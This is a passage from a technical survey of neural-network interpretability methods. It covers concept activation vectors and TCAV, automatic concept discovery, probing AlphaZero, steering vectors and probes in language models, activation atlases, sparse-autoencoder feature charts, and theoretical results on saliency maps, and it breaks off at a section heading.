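A region is bright only if it contains the concept and is relevant to the class. Finally, ConEx blanks out the concept's region and measures the relative drop in the probability of the class. If blanking out a beak lowers the probability from 0.8 to 0.6, the beak map gets a weight of 0.25. The final picture is the sum of the weighted maps of all the concepts.

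The resulting map is easier to read than an ordinary saliency map, but it depends on the concept vector, the relevance rule and the perturbation all being sound. A channel that responds to both beaks and branches could also make a branch look like evidence for "beak". Elisha and colleagues compute these maps only for convolutional networks. For vision transformers, they report how important each concept is to a class as a whole and regard locating the concepts in an image as an open problem.

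## How concept activation vectors are computed and tested

ConEx and similar methods start from concept vectors, so any error in those vectors carries over. Kim and colleagues find a concept vector with a linear classifier, without retraining or altering the network.

### From pictures to a score

To test whether a network's zebra predictions depend on stripes, an analyst

1. collects a concept set (pictures of striped things) and a negative set, usually random photographs;
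2. runs both sets through the network and records each picture's activation vector at one layer;
3. trains a linear classifier to tell the two groups of activation vectors apart, which amounts to finding a flat boundary between them;
4. takes the direction at right angles to that boundary, pointing towards the striped pictures, as the CAV;
5. computes, for each zebra photograph, how fast the zebra logit changes as the activations move along the CAV;
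6. counts the share of zebra photographs for which the logit rises.

Write $f_l(x)$ for the activations of image $x$ at layer $l$, $h_{l,k}$ for the rest of the network up to the logit of class $k$, and $v$ for the CAV, scaled to length 1. The quantity in step 5 is a directional derivative, which equals the gradient of the logit multiplied by the CAV:

$$S(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h_{l,k}(f_l(x) + \epsilon v) - h_{l,k}(f_l(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla h_{l,k}(f_l(x)) \cdot v$$

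With $X_k$ for the class's images, the TCAV score is

$$\mathrm{TCAV} = \frac{|\{x \in X_k : S(x) > 0\}|}{|X_k|}$$

Suppose a layer has only two units and the CAV for stripes is (0.8, 0.6). Three zebra photographs have logit gradients of (1, 0), (0.5, −1) and (−0.2, 0.5) at that layer. Their sensitivities are the dot products of these gradients with the CAV, which are 0.8, −0.2 and 0.14. Two of the three are positive, so the score is 2/3.

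If the first gradient were (100, 0), the sensitivity would be 80 but the score would still be 2/3, because the score depends only on the signs of the sensitivities. A concept with a sensitivity of 0.001 for every zebra would get a perfect score of 1 and rank above stripes. Kim and colleagues mention that the sizes could also be used, but they preferred a single number that is easy to read. Saturation also affects the score, since a saturated image counts as if the concept didn't matter.

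### Ruling out chance

Any two sets of pictures produce a CAV, even sets of random photographs. If the logit gradients of most zebras point in similar directions, a meaningless CAV may happen to have a positive dot product with nearly all of them and score close to 1. Swapping the two random sets would reverse the CAV and bring the score close to 0. Over many pairs of random sets, the scores should average about 0.5, so 0.5 is the expected score for a concept unrelated to the class.

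Kim and colleagues keep the concept pictures fixed and retrain the classifier against new batches of random pictures, typically 500 times. They then use a two-sided t-test to estimate how likely the scores would be if their true mean were 0.5. They halve the usual significance threshold because they are testing two hypotheses, and they discard any CAV that fails. In one layer of an ImageNet classifier, "dotted" scored high for zebras but failed the test.

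A concept can pass this test and still matter very little. If 500 scores have a mean of 0.52 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the t-statistic is about 4.5, which is highly significant, even though 0.52 is barely above the 0.5 that would indicate no relation. All the runs also use the same concept pictures, so the test doesn't show whether other pictures of stripes, or a different kind of negative set, would have given the same result.

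Related concepts, such as Kim and colleagues' example of brown hair and black hair, often have similar CAVs, which makes them hard to compare. To compute a relative CAV, an analyst replaces the random pictures with pictures of the rival concepts, and might train the classifier to separate stripes from dots and meshes. A high relative score means only that the logit rises as the activations become more striped and less dotted, which could happen because stripes raise it or because dots lower it.

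### What the first scores revealed

Kim and colleagues applied the method to two widely used ImageNet classifiers. Many results were sensible, with stripes mattering to zebras, the colour red to fire engines and Siberian huskies to dogsleds. Others suggested that the networks had learned biases from their training photographs. The concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", and a particular race was relevant to "ping-pong ball", although neither network had received labels for gender or race.

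Researchers suspected that networks associated dumbbells with arms, because pictures they had optimized to look like dumbbells to a network tended to include an arm holding the weight. TCAV measured this association, and 30 pictures per concept from an image search engine were enough for it to rank arms above the other concepts tested for the class "dumbbell". Kim and colleagues also compared TCAV's scores with an approximate ground truth, using networks they had trained on captioned pictures.

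The medical test used a network that grades diabetic retinopathy from 0 (none) to 4 (most severe). For level 4, the scores were high for the signs that doctors use and low for an irrelevant one. For level 1, the score was also fairly high for a type of aneurysm more typical of level 2. The network often graded level 1 eyes as level 2, and the weight it gave these aneurysms was a likely cause. The doctor who reviewed the results said she would like to tell the network to give these aneurysms less weight at level 1. Kim and colleagues did not test whether this would correct the grades.

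### Finding concepts automatically

*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduced ACE, which draws candidate concepts from a class's own images instead of relying on an analyst's guesses. ACE cuts 50 images of the class into segments at three resolutions, with 15, 50 and 80 segments per image, to capture textures, parts and whole objects. It resizes each segment, feeds it to the network and groups segments with similar activations. It then removes outliers from each group, treats the remaining segments as a concept set and computes a TCAV score for that set.

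In 100 ImageNet classes, ACE mostly found sensible concepts, such as the lettering on police vans. For basketball, though, the most important concept was the players' jerseys, not the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues found a jersey in 48 of the 50 training images they checked. Someone choosing concepts by hand would probably not have thought to collect pictures of jerseys.

Thirty people then tried to pick the odd one out among six image segments. They were right 99% of the time with ACE's concepts and 97% with concepts labelled by hand, so the groups were coherent. Participants agreed less on what the concepts were. On average, 56% chose the most common word or a synonym. Removing the five most important concepts made the network misclassify more than 80% of the images it had classified correctly. In 20 classes, the network also recognized more than 80% of collages made by scattering the top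 four concepts over a blank image. These tests support the ranking, but ACE can only find concepts that fit inside an image segment and recur across the class, so it would miss symmetry or the distance between two objects. It also relies on the network's own activations to measure how similar segments are.

### Reading a concept and using it

CAVs are used to claim that a concept can be read from a layer, or that the network uses the concept to reach its output. The linear classifier's accuracy is evidence for the first claim but doesn't establish the second, because a layer might encode an image's brightness even if brightness has no effect on the output.

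The last convolutional layer of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, has 100,352 activations, while an analyst may have only 120 pictures. With so many more activations than pictures, a linear classifier can separate almost any two groups it is trained on, so only its accuracy on new pictures is informative. Kim and colleagues tested classifiers on new pictures and found that colours were easy to detect from activations throughout the network, while objects and people became easier to detect in later layers.

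A CAV may also represent something other than its label. Kim and colleagues computed a CAV from pictures of CEOs and used it to sort pictures of stripes. The three top-ranked pictures showed pinstripes, presumably because CEOs wear suits and ties, so a high score for "CEO" could come from clothing.

TCAV addresses the second claim, but only for tiny steps along one direction. Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) object in *FaCT* that a network does not compute its output from concepts extracted after training, so any measure of those concepts' importance is an approximation. Their image classifier, also called FaCT, must pass its activations through a layer of learned concepts, and each logit is exactly the sum of the concepts' contributions. In one example, a "yellow" concept supplies 4.3% of the logit for "school bus". This answers the objection for networks built this way, but not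 for the many existing networks without such a layer.

### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. This makes it a good system for testing whether a network learns human concepts without being taught them. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) tested for well over a hundred concepts, from simple ones like having a pair of bishops to the overall evaluation of a position by Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program. They trained linear models, known as probes, to predict each concept from a layer's 16,384 activations, with a penalty that kept most weights at zero. They repeated this for every layer and at many stages of training, which showed which concepts the network had learned, when it learned them and in which layers.

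McGrath and colleagues scored probes for numerical concepts by $r^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that always guesses the average. For Stockfish's evaluation, $r^2$ passed 0.75 after ten layers once training had reached 64,000 steps. As controls, they trained probes on the raw board and on random targets. Some concepts, such as threats, were easiest to read in an early layer and much harder later. The network may use them for intermediate calculations and then discard them, or it may re-encode them in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

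McGrath and colleagues also examined the probe's largest errors in predicting Stockfish's evaluation. In all 12 cases where the probe overrated White's position, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation doesn't need to account for a half-finished exchange because Stockfish's search will play it out, but AlphaZero's network does.

McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that these results do not show that AlphaZero uses the concepts, because a probe may have found something that merely accompanies the concept. It is also not obvious how to intervene on a concept to test whether the network uses it. For example, if a queen cannot move without exposing its king to check, changing whether the queen is open to capture also changes other concepts. Altering the activations directly avoids that problem but may put the network in a state it never reaches in play.

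In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) computed vectors for strategic themes, shifted AlphaZero's activations slightly along them, and gave the network puzzles on the same themes. It solved more puzzles than it did without the shift, and the gain was larger for vectors that separated new examples more accurately. This is better evidence that the network uses the concepts than a probe's accuracy is, because the moves changed in the direction the concepts predict.

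They then looked for concepts that people did not already have. For a given position, they computed a vector whose dot product with AlphaZero's activations was higher along the line of play AlphaZero preferred than along inferior lines. They kept the vector only if its example positions could teach an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero and if it fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games. The first test eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. Four grandmasters attempted puzzles based on the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions and attempted new puzzles. Their success rates rose from 0% to 42%, 33% to 58%, 25% to 42% and 38% to 44%. Each attempt involved only 12 to 16 puzzles, so the last of these gains amounts to a single puzzle. The study also had no comparison group, and it counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The grandmasters' comments suggest that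 they understood many of the ideas, but the samples are too small to show how much they learned.

### Better estimates of the direction

The direction that best separates two sets of activations can differ from the change that the concept makes. Suppose a layer has two units that both respond to brightness, and a concept adds 1 to the first unit only. At brightness levels of 0, 1 and 2, pictures without the concept give activations of (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2), and pictures with it give (1, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 2). The linear classifier with the widest margin subtracts the second unit from the first, which cancels the brightness, so its CAV is (0.71, −0.71). If the logit is the first activation plus twice the second, adding the concept always raises it by 1. Yet the sensitivity along this CAV is 0.71 − 1.42 = −0.71 for every picture, so the TCAV score is 0.

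Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, call signals like the brightness in this example distractors. Their alternative, PatternCAV, looks for the direction that best explains how the activations change with the concept label. With yes-or-no labels, this is simply the difference between the two sets' average activations:

$$v_{\text{pattern}} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x \in P} f_l(x) - \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} f_l(x)$$

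Here $P$ is the concept set and $N$ is the negative set. In the example, the difference is (1, 0), which exactly matches the concept's effect, and the TCAV score is 1.

To test this on real networks, Pahde and colleagues made pairs of images that differed only in the concept, such as a photograph of a skin lesion with and without a timestamp. The shift in activations between the two images gave the concept's true direction. On three datasets, PatternCAVs were closer to this direction than classifier CAVs in all 13 convolutional layers of the network examined. The researchers also trained three networks on images of artificial birds whose classes differed in just one body part, so the networks had to use that part. PatternCAVs gave the most extreme TCAV scores possible for all three networks, but classifier CAVs did so for only one. Classifier CAVs were better at detecting whether an image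 contained the concept, and the researchers recommend them for that purpose.

Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025), in *FastCAV*, started from a different problem: training hundreds of classifiers on very long activation vectors takes too much time. FastCAV subtracts the average of all the pictures from the average of the concept pictures:

$$v_{\text{fast}} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x \in P} f_l(x) - \frac{1}{|P| + |N|}\sum_{x \in P \cup N} f_l(x)$$

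For ResNet-50, this took about 1 second per CAV, compared with 135 seconds for the usual classifier, and was slightly more accurate (89% against 87%). This speed let Schmalwasser and colleagues track textures in a whole network as it trained. They found, for example, that "wave" was the easiest texture to detect in the first block of layers but only the 32nd easiest in the last. They recommend using at least 60 examples per concept.

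Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, proved that FastCAV is a positive multiple of PatternCAV, so the two always give the same TCAV scores. Ridge regression, a common way to fit a linear classifier, also approaches the same direction when its penalty on large weights is strong. Other classifiers come fairly close in practice. For ResNet-50, Schmalwasser and colleagues measured an average cosine similarity of 0.84 between FastCAV and the usual classifier's CAV, which corresponds to an angle of about 33 degrees. An angle that large can still affect TCAV scores, because they depend only on the signs of the sensitivities and it is enough to reverse the sign of a small one.

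### The same directions in language models

Researchers who study language models compute the same vectors under other names. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) describes two standard methods. One takes the difference between the average activations of prompts with and without a concept, as PatternCAV does. The other takes the normal to a classifier's boundary, as the original CAV does. A linear probe uses such a vector to detect a concept. Researchers add a steering vector to the activations while the model generates text, to make the concept appear in the output. TCAV's sensitivity is the rate at which a logit changes when a tiny amount of the vector is added, so steering is a larger version of the same test.

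Probing and steering both rest on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model encodes concepts as directions. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) notes that the hypothesis has one definition tied to probing and another tied to steering. A mathematical account unifies the two definitions by measuring angles between vectors differently, but with ordinary angles, the best direction for probing need not be the best for steering.

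*AxBench* (2025) is a benchmark that compares methods for detecting concepts and for steering, using 500 concepts and two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model. As *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) summarizes the results, the difference of means detected concepts best, but asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than every method of steering through activations. In *AxBench*, another language model rates each steered text from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept, and the final score is the harmonic mean of these ratings. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, while a single 0 makes the whole score 0, so gibberish scores 0 even if it includes the concept. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes part of the ranking, arguing that sparse autoencoders, which learn a large dictionary of directions without concept labels,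 can beat the simple baselines.

Later work has examined why a good detector can be a poor steering vector. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricted probes to the directions with the most influence on later layers. Median detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%, and steering improved substantially, often matching difference-of-means vectors. Ordinary probes had evidently relied on signals that predict the concept but hardly affect the output, like the distractors in image networks. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) tested a continuous range of directions while holding the side effects of steering constant, and confirmed that the best direction for probing differs from the best one for steering. Probes also kept most of their accuracy when transferred from one language model to another, while difference-of-means vectors usually lost more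 of their steering effect.

Steering barely works for some concepts. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) tested 24 families of concepts. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, steering towards a continent raised the probability of the intended answer by as much as 0.77, but steering for parity (whether a number is odd or even) typically changed it by less than 0.01. The paper predicts how well steering will work from how well the model's output layer can decode the concept when applied directly to an earlier layer's activations. A concept may be present in a form too complicated for the output layer to decode, in which case adding a fixed vector does little.

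*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* found that medical language models' failures could be read from their activations but were not corrected by steering. Erasing the direction lowered performance by 3.6 percentage points, so the models depended on it. The paper argues that steering failed because the direction is entangled with other computations the task needs. Steering has worked better in some other settings. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) added probe weights to the activations of models that describe traffic scenes. In its examples, the descriptions changed as intended and otherwise stayed accurate.

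Whether steering counts as successful also depends on what is measured. *RAPTOR* (2026) chose steering strengths to push a probe's own estimate to 99.99%, and achieved this almost every time. This result shows only that the activations moved far enough along the probe's direction, so the paper judged the resulting text separately. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that even when the text changes as intended, steering has only identified a way to control the model. Claiming that the model has an internal variable for honesty, for example, would also require evidence that the same vector works on other kinds of text, leaves unrelated behaviour unchanged and combines predictably with the rest of the model's computation.

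## How activation atlases are built

An activation atlas starts from a network's activations, whereas a concept activation vector starts from a concept that a person has chosen. The atlas uses feature visualization to turn the activations into pictures, which a person can then try to name.

### Making an image for an activation

Feature visualization computes the same gradient as a saliency map but uses it to change the image. The program starts from random noise and repeatedly uses backpropagation to find the gradient of a chosen activation with respect to the pixels, then adjusts the pixels slightly to raise that activation. It can target a single unit, a channel, a class's logit or any direction in activation space.

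An analyst could instead search a collection of photographs for those that activate a unit most, but photographs also contain things that don't cause the activation. If all the top photographs show dogs on grass, the unit might be responding to the dogs or the grass. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert argue that optimization helps separate what activates the unit from what merely appears alongside it, because optimization adds only what raises the activation.

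Without further constraints, the optimization produces mostly noise. The image fills with fine, high-frequency patterns that activate the unit strongly but look meaningless to people. Olah and colleagues think these patterns are closely related to adversarial examples, which are images altered to make a network give a wrong answer. They attribute the patterns partly to pooling layers and to convolutions that skip positions, which create checkerboard patterns in the gradient.

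Legible pictures therefore require regularization, which restricts the images that the optimization can produce. One approach is to blur the image at every step or penalize differences between neighbouring pixels, although this also suppresses real edges. Another is to shift, rotate and rescale the image at random before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes can build up. A third uses a model of real photographs to keep the image realistic. This produces the most lifelike pictures, but a viewer can't tell whether a detail came from the network under study or from that model.

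Olah and colleagues also had the program adjust the strengths of the coarse and fine wave patterns that add up to the image, rather than its pixels, and scaled the patterns so that the fine ones didn't dominate. They ran 2,560 steps for each picture. At each step, the program shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, resized it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels. The researchers could not determine whether the wave patterns only speed up the optimization or also affect which picture it produces.

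Even a clear picture may show only one of the things that a unit responds to. One unit's picture contained eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the unit detected the tops of dogs' heads. The researchers then generated several pictures at once, with a reward for differences between them. Some had no eyes, and one had upward curves, so fur texture was a better description. Photographs supported this, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. However, the reward for variety can introduce details that have nothing to do with the unit. Later experiments also showed that someone can deliberately alter a network so that its visualizations mislead.

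### From a million activations to one chart

Carter and colleagues built their atlases from InceptionV1, a convolutional network known for winning the 2014 ImageNet competition. For each layer, they

1. ran a million ImageNet training photographs through the network and kept one activation vector from each, taken at a random position away from the edges;
2. used an algorithm called UMAP to place the vectors on a plane, with similar vectors close together;
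3. drew a grid over the plane and averaged the vectors in each cell;
4. made a feature visualization of each average and put it in its cell;
5. labelled each cell with the class that its vectors supported most.

InceptionV1 produces hundreds of activation vectors for a photograph, one for each overlapping patch. A picture in the atlas therefore represents a kind of patch, such as an ear or a stretch of water, and not necessarily a whole scene. A sample of 100,000 vectors was often sufficient, and building an atlas took between several minutes and several hours.

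UMAP is designed to keep each vector's nearest neighbours nearby when it flattens the space. It can do this only partly, because a 512-dimensional vector can have far more neighbours in different directions than fit around a point on a page. The resulting chart depends on the sample, the projection settings and the grid size, and later work has measured how much such choices matter.

For step 4, let $v$ be the average vector of a cell and $h_{x,y}$ the activation vector at one position in the image being optimized. The usual goal is to maximize the dot product of the two. Carter and colleagues multiplied it by a power of the cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle $\theta$ between them:

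$$\frac{(h_{x,y}\cdot v)^{n+1}}{(\|h_{x,y}\|\,\|v\|)^{n}} = (h_{x,y}\cdot v)\cos^n\theta$$

Suppose the average is (1, 0), one image produces the activations (2, 0) and another produces (3, 4). The dot products are 2 and 3, so the second image scores higher, even though it mostly activates a unit that is zero in the average. The cosines are 1 and 0.6. Multiplying each dot product by its cosine to the power $n = 4$ gives 2 and about 0.39, so the first image now scores higher.

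*Wider Networks Learn Better Features* (2019) gives the objective with a power of 4 and a floor of 0.1 on the angle term. The floor keeps the objective from vanishing when the initial noise produces activations nearly at right angles to the target. The recipe also whitens the averages, rescaling activation space so that activations vary equally in every direction. Carter and colleagues found that whitening improved the pictures but did not fully understand why.

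The labels come from a separate calculation. For each sampled vector, the program estimates the contribution to each class's logit by multiplying the activation by the logit's gradient. It then averages these contributions over each cell and labels the cell with the class that has the highest average. In the layer just before the class scores, the logits are a linear function of the activations, so the estimate is exact. In earlier layers, it can miss a contribution because of saturation. Labels in early layers are also somewhat arbitrary, because a texture alone rarely indicates a particular class.

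### Reading an atlas

In a middle layer, one region of the atlas shows animal heads. The regions below it show fur, then legs and feet, then bare ground, which gradually changes to beaches and open water. Other regions show text, people and round fruit. The cells that show water support the labels "starfish", "stingray" and "hippopotamus", although no animal is visible in them. This suggests that the network uses water as evidence for animals that live in it.

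Atlases of successive layers show concepts becoming more specific. The cells that support "cabbage" show a vague texture in an early layer, leaves that could belong to any plant in a middle layer, and leaves curled into balls in the last layer. Some concepts also combine in later layers. Sand and water appear in separate cells in the middle layer, each supporting "sandbar", and the last layer has cells that show sand and water together.

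A smooth path across the chart need not be smooth in the original activation space. Carter and colleagues traced one path through the fruit cells along which the fruits seemed to change in size and number, and another from a single person to a crowd. They drew both paths on the flat layout after it was made.

An analyst can study one class by building a class atlas from only the activation vectors that matter for that class. Carter and colleagues found pointed ears, white snouts and snowy or wooded backgrounds in the atlas for "red fox", and horns and rocky hillsides in the one for "ibex".

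The selection rule affects what a class atlas contains. One rule keeps a vector only if it supports the chosen class more than any other class. Another keeps every vector that contributes strongly to the chosen class, even if it contributes more to a different one. For example, vectors from images of fish may support "snorkel" strongly but support a kind of fish even more, so they would appear only under the second rule. For class atlases, Carter and colleagues projected the vectors with t-SNE instead of UMAP because it usually gave better results.

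### The patch experiment

Carter and colleagues found some odd associations when they compared two classes in one chart, placing cells further left or right according to which class the activations supported. In the chart for "grey whale" and "great white shark", a cell on the shark side looked like a baseball. They explained that the same detector responds to the red stitching on a baseball and to a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. In another comparison, a shape resembling part of a steam locomotive counted towards "scuba diver" over "snorkel", perhaps because the network uses the same detector for air tanks.

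They tested these readings by pasting pictures onto photographs. Adding a small baseball to a photograph of a grey whale changed the network's answer to "great white shark". A larger baseball changed it to "baseball". Noodles, which the atlas associated with "wok", were less effective at changing the answer for a frying pan, as the noodle cells' position nearer the middle of that chart had suggested.

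In a larger test, the researchers tried ten sample patches for each comparison on 1,000 ImageNet training photographs of the original class. The patches changed the model's answer to the intended class in about 40% of images. When the researchers chose the best of the four corners and the most effective size for each image, the rate rose to about 50%. They also tried patches of random noise, to check that the sample patches weren't working merely by covering the original object.

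This is good evidence that people can learn something true about a network from an atlas. The atlas led to the unexpected prediction that a baseball would make the network mistake a whale for a shark, and the network's answers confirmed it. The test was also independent of the atlas, since it used ordinary photographs and the network's final output.

However, the evidence covers only a small part of an atlas. Carter and colleagues tested one network and picked the class pairs themselves, without a systematic search. They acknowledge that many comparisons yield no such patch and that some cells have no effect. Their success rate therefore applies only to the patches they chose to test and can't be used to estimate how often an atlas is right. They also chose the best corner and size for each image, which gave each patch several chances to succeed.

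The experiment also does not establish why a patch works. A baseball could favour "great white shark" through a detector shared with teeth, as the researchers suggest, or through some other feature of the ball. Determining which explanation is right would require testing the detector itself. Adversarial patches, which a program optimizes to fool the network, would fool it much more reliably.

### When an average matches no input

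Averaging can create an activation vector that no image in the sample produced. Suppose a layer has one unit for fur and one for water, and each patch shows either fur, which gives the vector (1, 0), or water, which gives (0, 1). If UMAP puts equal numbers of both in one cell, their average is (0.5, 0.5). Feature visualization then makes an image that activates both units equally, perhaps something like wet fur, which no patch in the sample showed.

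The emphasis on angle makes this more likely. Compare two images whose activation vectors have length 1, one showing only fur, (1, 0), and one showing the mixture, (0.71, 0.71). Their dot products with the average are 0.5 and 0.71. Multiplying each by the fourth power of the cosine gives scores of 0.125 and 0.71, so the mixture scores more than five times as high. The optimization is working correctly, but the network never produced the activation it targets.

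The picture and the label in such a cell can also disagree, because the label summarizes real patches while the picture shows their average, a combination that no patch contains. Suppose the "otter" logit equals the smaller of the fur and water activations, so that it rises only when both appear together. Activation times gradient is then zero for both (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the cell's attribution to "otter" is zero. The average vector, if it occurred, would give an otter logit of 0.5.

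Most cells should be less extreme than this example, because vectors at right angles to each other would usually land far apart on the chart. The problem is more likely where two regions of the chart meet, or where the flat layout has placed unrelated vectors close together. An analyst can check a cell by measuring the cosine between its average and each vector in it. The cosine is only 0.71 in the example, and it would be 1 if all the vectors in the cell were identical.

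Carter and colleagues also tried clustering the vectors in the original space, using three methods including k-means. The centre of a tight cluster is close to activations that really occur, but they found the pictures less interpretable. They also wanted an atlas that people could zoom into, which is easier with a grid. However, they judged the pictures by eye, and a picture can be easier to interpret without being more faithful.

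### What the layout leaves out

A layer can combine its units in an enormous number of ways, and an atlas shows only combinations that occurred in the sample. Carter and colleagues say that this completely loses the compositional structure of the activations. In the fur and water example, a viewer looking at a cell showing wet fur would not learn from it that wet fur is the sum of two directions, each with its own cell elsewhere. The atlas is therefore little help in predicting how the network would respond to a new combination.

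Atlases of different layers also place similar features in unrelated positions, so readers can't follow a cell from one layer to the next by its position. *TopoAct* (2019) represents activations as a graph whose nodes are clusters, and can highlight a chosen class in three adjacent layers at once, which makes the layers easier to compare by eye. Following a particular branch from layer to layer is harder, and the paper leaves it to future work.

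Comparing two networks raises the same difficulty. Even when they differ only slightly, it is hard to learn anything by comparing their atlases. Carter and colleagues considered this a serious limitation, since an engineer who changes a network usually wants to know what changed inside it.

### Charts of features in language models

Researchers have since applied the idea to language models, but most of their charts show directions instead of averaged activations. The directions come from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild each activation vector $x$ from a few entries in a large dictionary:

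$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

Each $d_i$ is a direction, which researchers call a feature. $f_i(x)$ is how active the feature is, and $b$ is a constant vector. Most of the $f_i(x)$ are zero for any one input. If the dictionary contains (1, 0) for "fur" and (0, 1) for "water", an otter in water is the sum of the two. The chart has a point for each feature and requires no averaging. Because the inputs are text, people interpret a point by reading passages that activate its feature.

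Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used UMAP to chart features from a one-layer language model with 512 units in the layer they studied. One chart combined dictionaries of 512 and 4,096 features, which was possible because both described the same activation space. Related features, such as those for Arabic script, clustered together. Larger dictionaries split features into narrower ones. For example, one feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, became three when the dictionary grew from 512 to 4,096 features, and more at 16,384. The number of points in a region therefore depends on both the dictionary's size and the model.

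Bricken and colleagues also found a way to compare two models without relying on chart positions, which have no common meaning across charts. They ran both models on the same text and matched each feature to the one in the other model with the most similar activity. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 when they matched individual units. This was an easy case, because the two models had the same design and training data and differed only in their random starting points.

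Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, extended the method to Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet, with dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features. The neighbours of a Golden Gate Bridge feature included features for Alcatraz and other places in San Francisco. Features for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite were further away, and those for tourist attractions in other countries were further still. The team measured closeness by the angle between the features' original directions and provided the UMAP chart for exploration.

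A model can have a concept that is missing from such a chart. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. Rarely mentioned concepts were the most likely to be missing. About 65% of the features in that dictionary were "dead", meaning they never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

A feature's position also doesn't show whether the model uses it. To test that, Templeton and colleagues changed the features directly, as others do with steering vectors. When they set the bridge feature to ten times its maximum activity, the model described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Like the baseball patches, this tests an interpretation by making a change and observing its effect on the output.

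In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) tested whether the clusters on these charts are real or created by the flattening. They took about 16,000 features from Google's Gemma 2 model and grouped them twice, once only by whether they tended to be active in the same stretches of text and once only by direction. The two groupings agreed more than chance would predict, by 954 standard deviations. This shows that the agreement is real, but with so many features it doesn't show that the groupings match closely. One group consisted mainly of features for code and mathematics. The result supports the broad regions on the charts, because it shows that features that are active together tend to point in similar directions.

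Small distances on a chart are less trustworthy. In *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025) give an example in which UMAP distorts the closeness of two features for music albums that are nearest neighbours in the original space. Their tool displays a second view beside the UMAP chart. To build this view, it covers the features with overlapping balls in the original space, draws each ball as a node and links two nodes if their balls share a feature. The links therefore reflect proximity in the original space, although the radius of the balls is another setting to choose. The tool shows only features that match a list of concepts, so it again depends on somebody having thought of the concept.

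Some newer charts place points without using the directions. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (Marcílio-Jr and Eler, 2026) charts 36,864 features from SmolLM2, a small open model. For each feature, another language model generated a short description from up to 16 passages that activated it most. The chart places features with similar descriptions together. Users start from an overview and open a region to see more detail, which reduces clutter. But two features with similar descriptions may have quite different directions, and a poor description puts a feature in the wrong place, so such a chart is better for finding features than for showing how the model's activation space is arranged.

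*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies UMAP to the directions themselves to see how features related to suicide risk are arranged in models trained on different datasets. The paper describes this use as mainly exploratory and qualitative. If each model has its own layout, the charts are hard to compare, as atlases are, because a difference between them may come from UMAP rather than from the models.

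## Mathematical results on what saliency maps can show

A proof covers every network that meets its assumptions, whereas an experiment such as pasting a baseball onto a photograph tests an explanation of one network. A proof can therefore rule out a whole family of saliency maps for a given purpose, but the networks people use may not meet its assumptions.

### Maps that redraw the image

Guided backpropagation produces sharp images of objects, but its images for different classes look almost the same. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, explained both facts by analysing an untrained network. It has one convolutional layer with ReLU units, followed by logits that are weighted sums of the units' outputs, and all its weights are random with a mean of zero. If the network has enough filters, guided backpropagation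 approximately returns the input image, whichever class the analyst chooses.

A filter is the set of weights that a convolutional unit applies to a small patch of the image. For each patch $y$, guided backpropagation adds up the filters $w$ that responded to it, each multiplied by the positive part of the weight $v$ that connects it to the logit. Random filters point in every direction, but those that responded all point at least partly towards $y$. Averaging cancels everything except this shared part. If the weights have standard deviation $c$, the average is

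$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(v,0)\; w\; \mathbf{1}(w\cdot y>0)\big] = \frac{c^2}{2\pi}\,\frac{y}{\|y\|}$$

The map shows a patch with the values (3, 4) as a multiple of (0.6, 0.8), which is the same pattern scaled to unit length. The class affects only $v$, and the positive part of $v$ has the same average for every class. The ordinary gradient also keeps the negative values of $v$, so it averages to zero and its map of this network is noise.

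DeconvNet ignores whether a filter responded, so it produces noise here too. Adding a max-pooling layer makes DeconvNet redraw the image too, though never perfectly, because the layer mostly selects units that did respond. Redrawing the image also requires small patches. About 1,000 colour filters of size 3 × 3 are enough for an accurate copy. A network with 70,000 units that each take the whole image as input gave a worse picture than one with 64 small filters.

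The theorem does not apply directly to trained networks, whose weights are not random. Nie and colleagues argue less formally that trained filters let through only some patches, such as those with edges, and that this filtering hardly depends on the class, so the result is a partial copy of the image. They tested this on VGG-16, a common image classifier, by imperceptibly altering a photograph of a panda so that the network labelled it "busby", a fur hat. The gradient map changed a lot, but the other two pictures barely did.

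### Rules that forget the later layers

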